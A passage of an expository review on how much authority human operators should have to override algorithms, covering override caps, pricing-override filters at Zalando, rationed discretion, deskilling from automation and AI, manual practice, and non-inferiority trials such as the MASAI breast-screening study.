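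In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference. The average error was 110 bicycles with the cap and 100 with unlimited changes, but the difference was not significant. The comparison also favoured unlimited changes because everyone in that group saw the model's forecasts, while people in the capped group who declined the model never saw them.

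Where people are free to ignore an algorithm, giving them a small amount of authority to override it can increase its use enough to offset any harm from their changes. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found that participants handed pricing to an algorithm significantly more often when they could override it. Where the algorithm acts by default and staff cannot decline it, override authority does less to increase acceptance, so the changes themselves have to improve decisions.

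A fixed cap restricts operators most when the algorithm is badly wrong and a large correction would be most useful. In the sales forecasts studied by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, large downward changes were the ones that usually helped, and a small cap would have limited them. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cap may not improve forecasts when people have important private information. A sensible compromise is to accept small changes automatically and have someone review large ones.

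### Blocking overrides predicted to do harm

An organisation can also assess each override before it takes effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount of 0–70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, can replace it with a deeper discount. They may notice a change in fashion before it shows up in the data, but they give a product the same discount in every country. Other managers approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only the overall level of discounts, so their approval does little to catch individual mistakes.

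The researchers ranked the managers' prices by how well they were expected to do compared with the algorithm's. The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only the worst-ranked half of the managers' prices. For 15 days, the company blocked those prices in a randomly chosen part of the sample, without the managers' knowledge. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the company blocked all the managers' prices in the chosen part of the sample, regardless of rank. Managers had changed the price in about 7% of all product-country combinations.

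| Effect of blocking managers' prices | 12 countries, worst-ranked half | Eight countries, products with a manager's price | Eight countries, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | −0.3% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −6% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −4% (not significant) |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

Blocking the worst-ranked prices clearly raised profit, but the figure of 237% is less dramatic than it looks because it is relative to a small total. With the managers' prices, one half of the sample would have made a profit and the other half a loss, and these partly cancelled out. Fifteen days is also a short time in fashion. With sales down by 65%, the company would have had more clothes left over, which it might have had to sell cheaply later. A company that wanted to protect revenue would have considered the same result a serious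 failure.

When the company blocked all the managers' prices, revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, but the effect on profit was unclear, with a plausible range from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides cut profit on those products by 32%, while blocking the worse-ranked half raised it by about 10%. That rise could be chance, though the earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that the worst overrides do harm. A filter that removes mainly the worst overrides raises override precision, so the remaining ones can pass the break-even rule even if the full set would fail it.

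The ranking depends on the algorithm's own forecasts, which estimate how many units of each product would sell at 15 levels of discount. Suppose a coat costs the company €20. The algorithm recommends a price of €40 and forecasts 100 sales, for a profit of €2,000. A manager wants to charge €30, for which the algorithm forecasts 130 sales and a profit of €1,300. A filter would block the change because it appears to lose €700. But suppose the manager has noticed that the style is going out of fashion, and the coat would really sell only 30 at €40 and 80 at €30. The profits would then be €600 and €800, so the filter would have blocked an improvement because, as with the delivery firm's route planner, the system evaluates a correction using the estimates the operator is trying to correct.

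The algorithm uses these forecasts to find the best price, yet they sometimes favour a manager's price over the algorithm's. Huelden and colleagues propose that this happens because the algorithm works under safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can set prices outside those limits, and the forecast sometimes favours those prices. If so, managers are partly contributing a second opinion on when to relax a limit. The filter lets that contribution through but is much less suited to recognising knowledge that contradicts the forecast.

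The experiments split the overrides at the middle of the ranking and did not look for the best cutoff. A company that adopts such a filter should still let through a small random sample of the overrides it would normally block. Otherwise it can't learn how the blocked overrides would have performed or notice if the filter becomes unreliable. When the company in the experiments blocked managers' prices, the same product's price varied more between countries, which suggests that some of the harm came from uniform discounts. Letting managers set discounts by country might be a simpler remedy for that harm and preserve more of their knowledge than blocking their prices, though it would give them more work.

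### Rationing overrides

Sometimes the number of overrides is limited because each one uses up something scarce, such as a hospital bed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can override a default rule *K* times over *T* periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override only if

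gain now ≥ value of the future with *k* overrides left − value of the future with *k* − 1 left,

where *k* is the number the caseworker still has. The right-hand side is what one saved override is worth.

With two periods and one override, the calculation is short. Suppose the gain is 0 half the time and otherwise 2 or 10 with equal chance. An override saved for the last period is worth

½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3

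on average. The caseworker should therefore use it now only for a gain of at least 3, which means taking a 10 and passing up a 2. This policy yields 4.75 on average, compared with 4.5 for using the override at the first opportunity. With three periods to go, the threshold rises to 4.75, because there are more chances of a 10. With two overrides for two periods it falls to zero, since there is no reason to save.

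If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases. The override rate depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, and waiting for a larger gain is worthwhile when a few cases matter far more than the rest. If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10, the average would still be 3, but both would be above the threshold and the caseworker should take either.

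The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. There was no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the caseworkers' usual rule from their decisions and counted departures from it. When more transitional places had recently opened, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the usual rule. Departures were more common on Mondays and early in the financial year. This is weak evidence that the caseworkers were rationing their discretion, because they had no formal budget of overrides and staffing could explain the timing.

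In this model, an override never does harm, because its gain is zero or positive by definition and the caseworker knows its size before deciding. A larger budget therefore never lowers performance, so the model shows how to use a limited number of overrides but not how many an organisation should allow in order to limit mistakes. In practice, a budget may encourage bad overrides near the end of the period, when operators have no reason to save the ones they have left.

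A ration of overrides can reduce errors if operators use it on the cases where they are most likely to be right, but there is some reason to doubt that they will. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Operators can also run out of overrides when they still need them. A nurse who has used the month's last override must still be able to stop a dangerous dose, so rationing is much better suited to allocating scarce places than to safety decisions.

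### Authority by demonstrated skill

Operators differ in skill, as the bail judges did, so an organisation may want to give more authority to those who use it well. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to do this for doctors who predicted which pregnancies were at risk of a bad outcome. The doctors worked in a Chinese programme of free health checks for couples planning a pregnancy.

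The researchers estimated the shares of risky and normal pregnancies that each doctor flagged as risky. Some doctors flagged almost everyone and others almost no one, so the researchers compared each doctor with an equally cautious version of the algorithm. The bail study similarly compared judges with the algorithm at the judges' own release rates.

The algorithm replaced only the doctors it outperformed with 95% probability, which was 46.1% of them. On separate data, the algorithm and the remaining doctors together raised the share of risky pregnancies detected by 46.6% and cut the false alarm rate by 10.1%, compared with the doctors alone. These results were calculated from past records and were not tested in a trial.

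Small samples are a serious problem for any such scheme. The typical doctor had about 400 cases. If one pregnancy in 20 goes wrong, only 20 of those cases show whether the doctor can spot a risky one. A doctor who catches 10 of the 20 has an estimated success rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%. Overrides are often rarer still. If 18 of a clerk's 30 overrides were right, the clerk's estimated precision is 60%, but the true figure could easily be below 50%. Ruling that out with reasonable confidence would take about 90 overrides at the same success rate.

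New authority can also take time to have an effect. When a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices, the managers began to do so only after two months, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*. A one-month trial would therefore have shown almost no effect.

The car-parts retailer described earlier combined the results of many buyers, which let it show that their overrides were profitable for new products. Granting authority by type of case is therefore often more practical than granting it by person, at least until someone has a long record.

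A doctor who is less accurate than the algorithm may still add useful information, as the clerk who knew about the strike did. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes testing whether experts add such information and, where they don't, considering giving them less power to override or fully automating the decision. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly argues that organisations should ask whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm they could feasibly use. If a doctor is less accurate than the algorithm but adds information, the hospital should probably feed the doctor's assessment into the algorithm.

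Judging people by their overrides also changes how they behave. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a firm that must infer which workers are skilled, and so predict better than the algorithm, and which are unskilled and predict worse. If only skilled workers departed from the algorithm, doing so would signal skill, and unskilled workers would have a reason to imitate them. The paper proves that workers in this situation never use the algorithm efficiently. Rewarding a good record with more authority could strengthen this temptation, so an organisation should give as much credit for correctly leaving the system alone as for correctly overriding it.

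Skill-based authority can be unfair to the people affected as well as to staff. The algorithm would have replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. Township patients might well get better predictions as a result, but they would be less likely to have a doctor with the authority to correct the algorithm's mistakes about them. An accuracy test can also miss bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges' departures from algorithmic advice on sentencing were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. A court that granted authority based on accuracy alone could leave that pattern in place.

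### Recommendations that are costly to reject

Operators may have less freedom in practice than the rules give them because, as with the bail judges, rejecting a recommendation may bring extra blame if things go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra penalty for being wrong after rejecting a recommendation. If the algorithm recommends jail, a judge releases the defendant only if

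risk ≤ *n* / (*n* + *m* + *b*),

where *n* is the harm of jailing someone needlessly, *m* is the harm of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court, and *b* is the extra blame. The risk is the judge's own estimate after seeing the recommendation.

Suppose *n* is 1 and *m* is 3. Without extra blame, the judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If the extra blame, *b*, is 4, the limit falls to 12.5%, and defendants with risks between 12.5% and 25% stay in jail even though the judge has good reason to release them. The judge has the same formal authority as before, but private information now affects fewer decisions. An organisation that sees few overrides may conclude that its staff agree with the system when they are really afraid to disagree.

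McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give recommendations less often when a judge would face extra blame for rejecting them, and give none when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation gives the judge less information, but it also removes the extra blame. Replacing recommendations with risk scores may not be enough, because a judge may read a high score as advice to jail the defendant.

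Record-keeping can have the same effect if staff must justify every override in writing but write nothing when they agree, because agreeing is then easier. The override log still needs those reasons, so it is fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted recommendations as well. Where a mistaken override would be very harmful, an organisation may want to make rejection harder, but it should do so deliberately and count it as a limit on staff authority.

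### Discretion as a protection against gaming

A fixed rule can also lose accuracy because people learn how to exploit it. Suppose a lender's algorithm relies partly on applicants' own reports of their prospects, which nobody can check. Applicants who know the rule can give whichever answer gets them the larger loan, so the lender may learn very little from their answers.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows mathematically how some human discretion could help. In the model, loan applicants always want the most favourable decision and can report anything without penalty. If an algorithm decides every case by a fixed rule, the lender cannot guarantee a better result than it would get by ignoring the reports. It can guarantee a better result if a person decides some cases and works out what each report implies about the applicant.

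Applicants will keep giving two different answers only if they expect to do equally well with either. If the algorithm treats one answer better, the human decision-maker must treat it worse, and a sensible decision-maker will do that only if weaker applicants tend to give it. The answers therefore carry some information, which the lender can take into account when designing the rule. In the best design, the algorithm still decides most cases.

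This result is theoretical, and it sets aside the important possibility that every applicant gives the same answer, which this kind of discretion cannot prevent. It also assumes that the person reasons correctly about applicants' motives. Still, it is a reason to keep some discretion even when people are less accurate than the algorithm.

In the model, chance determines which cases the person decides. A right to override does not have this effect if staff rarely use it, so the lender would need to send a random share of applications to staff who can decide them freely. The lender can easily limit the direct loss of accuracy. If staff decide 5% of cases and are four percentage points less accurate than the algorithm, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points.

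## Keeping operators able to use their authority

A lender that lets staff decide a random 5% of applications also keeps them in practice. When operators' authority is restricted, they usually lose skills through disuse, so their overrides get worse and the next audit seems to justify restricting them further. Each restriction can pass the break-even rule, which depends on how well operators perform now, but together the restrictions can leave the organisation with nobody able to take over when the system fails.

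*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants and aircraft, where designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which usually includes taking over in an emergency. At that point the plant probably has a fault that may call for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has taken away the daily work that would have maintained those skills. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

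### Skill, awareness and effort

Automation can weaken an operator's skill, awareness of the current situation, or effort, and each needs a different remedy.

Operators lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and leaves it swinging around the target. After years of only watching the automation, an experienced operator may become inexperienced again. When the readings swing, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong.

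Mental skills may fade more than manual ones. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had learned to fly manually but had since relied mostly on automation. Their handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were rusty but largely intact. The pilots did much worse at tracking the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising instrument failures. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause greater losses than autopilots because the assistants take over more of the thinking. They also warn that experts may not notice their skills fading, since a surgeon whose assisted operations go well has little reason to doubt their own skill.

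Even a highly skilled operator can lack awareness of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation gets no such preparation, so even a quick response may rest on very little information. According to the 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, drivers who turn to other tasks are also less aware of the situation when using either adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving than when driving manually. Findings on how often drivers look away in partly automated cars are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025).

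How much effort operators put into checking an automated system is partly their choice. An operator may have the skill and the information to catch an error but stop checking because the system is nearly always right. More training does little to solve this problem.

### Performance before and after a failure

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the automation did more of the work at a given stage, or also took over later stages such as choosing and executing actions. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means a result always rose as automation increased, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it showed no consistent trend.

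| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The correlations measure how consistent the direction of these effects was, not how much performance changed. The evidence is weakest for workload, which clearly increased with more automation in two experiments but showed no relationship to it in four.

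The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure seems to rest on only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, and they recommend leaving operators some part in those choices wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. They found no level of automation below which its benefits come without drawbacks.

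Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways. That is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a power station, but the direction of the effect is still plausible.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the pattern in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. For half of the participants, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant judged whether they would conflict and intervened if so. For the other half, the automation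 resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which participants had to notice and resolve themselves.

Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. They did not resolve significantly fewer of these conflicts. Their workload was slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. The experiment supports the earlier pattern for speed but not clearly for accuracy or workload. Designers should allow for a delay like this when they check whether operators have time to intervene.

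### Skill after working with AI

The most discussed evidence on AI and skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors in Poland did without AI, comparing those done before their centres began using it regularly with those done after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*

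The study was not randomized, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

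| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this group did about as well after the AI was gone as before. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

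The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial also cannot rule out a substantial loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase.

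Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging but also limited. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Since the evidence doesn't settle whether doctors will lose skill, a hospital that adopts AI can check by having its doctors do a regular share of examinations without it and comparing the results over time, preferably at a similar workload.

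### Better AI and less effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can follow the AI's recommendation or spend effort on finding the right answer. Suppose the recruiter considers checking worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks and is always right. If it is right 92% of the time, the recruiter follows it without checking and is right only 92% of the time.

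To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They decided from limited information which applicants had strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could score their answers against the applicants' real test results. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice.

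Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 30 seconds on each application and followed the AI's advice 53% of the time. Those with the 85% accurate AI spent 19 seconds and followed it 74% of the time. This is good evidence that people check less when they have a better AI, although how often recruiters clicked for more details did not differ significantly between the groups.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI on a ten-point score that included their confidence, but only at the edge of statistical significance. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, they were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 74% for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

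Dell'Acqua concludes that the best combined performance may require a lower-quality AI. These results are a poor reason to choose one, because the 85% AI alone would have beaten both groups by about ten percentage points. People using the 85% AI checked less, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations. A firm would do better to restrict overrides than to buy a worse AI. Lower effort would matter more where operators know things the AI doesn't, since operators who stop reading applications can't use what only they would notice.

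### Operators who do not step in

Some operators don't intervene even when they are paying attention. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, studied a virtual character that listens to people talk and gives short replies. A remote operator could hear the conversation and speak through the character at any time. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to take over when the conversation was breaking down, but nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated the system no better than one with no operator.

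Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when to step in. The team therefore added on-screen prompts with a reason to take over, such as the user being silent for more than four seconds or the character giving three stock replies in a row. With these prompts, operators took over a median of 4.5 times per eight-minute conversation. Users rated this version higher than the fully automatic one for empathy and interest, but not significantly higher for naturalness, timing or overall satisfaction.

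The prompts probably helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. One operator, who knew the purpose of the research, handled all 20 conversations and was allowed to take over only when prompted. This operator had less authority than those in the pilots but used it more. A designer who wants to keep using the operator's private information could show prompts and also let the operator step in without one.

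### Practice, alarms and automation that varies

The most direct way to maintain skill is to let operators do the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Some operators want this anyway. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to stay for the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. Macnamara and colleagues report that the FAA has recommended regular manual flying, after a rise in near misses and other signs that pilots' skills were declining. Comparing crews who practise different amounts would help show whether this works, since a recommendation isn't evidence that it does. Results from Casner's pilots suggest that practice should include navigating and diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls.

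Where manual work is too dangerous or expensive, operators can practise on a simulator. Bainbridge notes that a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. If a fault appears as changes over time, the simulator must reproduce those changes. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems from the information available. People who have learned only to follow instructions may be lost when the instructions don't fit.

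Practice won't keep operators alert in front of a screen where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch such a screen effectively for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, but someone must still notice if an alarm fails, and too many flashing lights confuse people. Requiring a written log is a poor substitute because operators can copy down numbers without noticing what they are, and they can probably click "approve" just as inattentively. Bainbridge also advises against creating artificial failures to keep operators alert, since operators may stop trusting the system.

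Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor variables for unusual movements as well as checking their final values, and that the systems fail obviously. For example, an autopilot pushing harder and harder to keep an aircraft level should warn the pilot before it reaches its limit.

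Adaptive automation adjusts how much it helps to suit the operator's workload or condition. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers fixing its type and level in advance. An adaptive system could take on more when the operator is overloaded and hand work back when the workload is light, which would also give the operator some practice.

Griffiths and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this idea. Their participants rated their workload and fatigue on a ten-point scale every three minutes. When participants rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. A system that could detect overload might therefore step in before performance dropped.

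But the help might slow the operator's response to the next failure, as the higher degree of automation did in the same experiment. The warning signs are also unreliable. When operators' trust in the automation rose, they responded more slowly in an earlier study by the same group but resolved more of the missed conflicts in this one. Real air traffic controllers can't pause every three minutes to fill in ratings, and the researchers did not test a system that adapted to such ratings. Until somebody has tested one with professionals, a fixed schedule of manual work seems safer, and it also helps operators keep track of which tasks are theirs.

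### When practice repays its cost

Manual practice usually lowers performance a little while the automation works. It is still worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > *L*,

where *L* is the loss from practice now, *p* is the probability of a later failure, and *G* is how much better a practised operator handles that failure than an unpractised one.

Take the program that answers a company's customers, and suppose it gets 6% of replies wrong while a practised clerk working alone gets 15% wrong. In the first month, the program works normally, but clerks write 200 of the 10,000 replies themselves to stay in practice. This adds 18 wrong replies. In the second month, the program may break down and leave the clerks to write 2,000 replies. If they have practised, they get 300 wrong. If they haven't, they get 25% wrong, or 500. Practice then saves 200 wrong replies, so it pays if the chance of a breakdown is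 above 18/200, or 9%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Change to the example | Chance of a breakdown needed for practice to pay |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| Practice preserves only half as much skill | 18% |
| Clerks write 600 replies for practice, with no extra benefit | 27% |
| A wrong reply during a breakdown does five times as much harm | 1.8% |

The last row shows why rare failures can justify regular practice in aviation or medicine. The row above shows that more practice isn't always better, so an organisation should find out the minimum its operators need.

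The company must also count both months when it compares performance with the floor. In the first month, practice lowers the share of correct replies from 94% to 93.82%. If the company counts only months when the program works, practice will always look like a loss, and a manager under pressure to improve the figures will be tempted to stop the practice.

A company can reduce *L* by choosing practice cases where mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct, or by using a simulator, where practice takes only staff time and money. But clerks who practise only on simple questions may be no better prepared for difficult ones, so the practice with the lowest *L* may also increase *G* the least.

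## Testing for the point where performance begins to fall

An organisation's records show how well its operators used the authority they had. To find out how they would do with more, it has to try several levels of authority and compare the results:

1. Define a few levels of authority, each of which includes everything the level below it allows.
2. Choose the performance measure, the reference level and the largest acceptable loss before anyone sees a result.
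3. Assign operators or cases to the levels at random.
4. Compare each level with the reference, counting every case and not only those in which the operator stepped in.
5. Starting from the lowest level, stop at the first one that fails. The level below it is the limit.

Testing only two levels of human control is rarely enough, because performance may rise before it falls. In the invented customer-service example, performance rose from 90% to 94% when the clerk could override refunds, then fell to 88% when the clerk could override every reply. A company that tested only no override and full override would conclude that clerks lower performance, and would miss the four-point gain from letting them override refunds.

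The ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening trial offers weak evidence that performance peaks at an intermediate level of human control. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. However, the margins of error overlap, and the two radiologists worked without AI, so more than the amount of human control differed.

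*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly varied how much control people had over an AI agent. In the experiment, 248 people used the agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could correct each action as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

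| What the user could change | Average over all six tasks | Setting an alarm | Exchanging currency | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 95% | 0% | 6% |
| Actions | 53% | 89% | 0% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 82% | 13% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but they combine real effects in opposite directions. The agent's plan for the alarm was already right, so editing it could only make it worse. Its plan for the currency exchange combined two transactions into one step, and only users who could edit the plan could fix this. For the trip, the plan was good, but the agent often picked the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. An organisation should therefore plot performance against authority for each main type of case as well as overall. The experiment also shows that levels of authority can't always be ranked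 from least to most, since the right to edit a plan doesn't include the right to correct an action.

### Assigning operators or cases

A company can randomise individual cases, so that the same clerk has wide authority over some queries and narrow authority over others. It can then compare each clerk's performance under both levels of authority, which requires fewer clerks. But people carry habits from one case to the next.

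Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analysed how repeated exposure to an algorithm's advice can bias trials that show or hide that advice. If people agree with the algorithm more as they see more of its advice, this habit forms more slowly in a trial that shows the advice in only half of the cases than it would in normal use. The trial then gives a biased estimate of the effect of always showing the advice. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

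Randomising whole operators avoids the bias but needs more people. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more informative version, in which some operators always have the advice, some never do, some start partway through and some stop partway through. The same design would work for authority. Suppose that in the sixth month, clerks who have never had wide authority get 93% of replies right, those who received it that month get 95%, and those who have had it from the start get 92%. Wide authority then raises accuracy by two points at first, but habit lowers it by three, a net loss of one point that a one-month trial would miss. Comparing clerks who lose wide authority that month with those who never had it would show whether having had it changed how well they work without it.

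This design needs at least two operators for every period of the trial, so a trial with ten monthly periods needs at least 20. It also leaves fewer operators for the main comparison. A small organisation is probably better off assigning each operator to one level and running the trial long enough for habits to settle.

### Showing that performance has not fallen

Researchers often mistakenly treat two groups as equal when they find no significant difference between them. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives two of the reasons this is wrong: the sample may be too small, or the study may be unable to detect a difference that exists. The second problem would occur if a company tested its clerks only on questions so easy that everybody got them right.

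In He and colleagues' experiment, users who could correct actions scored one point lower on accuracy than users who could change nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the spread of scores, the margin of error was about six points either way, so letting users correct actions could have lowered accuracy by as much as seven points or raised it by as much as five.

A non-inferiority test instead checks whether any loss is smaller than the agreed margin. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, recommends fixing the margin in the trial's plan and then calculating a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval is on the right side of the margin. For authority, a level passes if

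lower end of the interval for *P*(*C*) − *P*₀ > −*δ*.

With a margin of one percentage point, four results might look like this:

| Interval for the change in performance | Significant difference? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to +0.8 points | No | Yes |
| −3.0 to +2.0 points | No | No, because a loss of three points is still possible |
| −0.8 to −0.2 points | Yes, worse | Yes, because the loss is within the margin |
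| −2.5 to −1.2 points | Yes, worse | No |

The second level fails for lack of evidence and might pass in a larger trial, whereas the fourth fails because its performance is too much worse. An organisation should record the reason for each failure, since only a lack of evidence is a reason to test the same level again.

The largest recent example is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those with a score of 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per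 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The margin was 20%, so the ratio had to stay below 1.20. The trial passed narrowly and would have failed with a 15% margin. The 20% margin allowed about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial is strong evidence that the whole arrangement is safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second reader, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the first.

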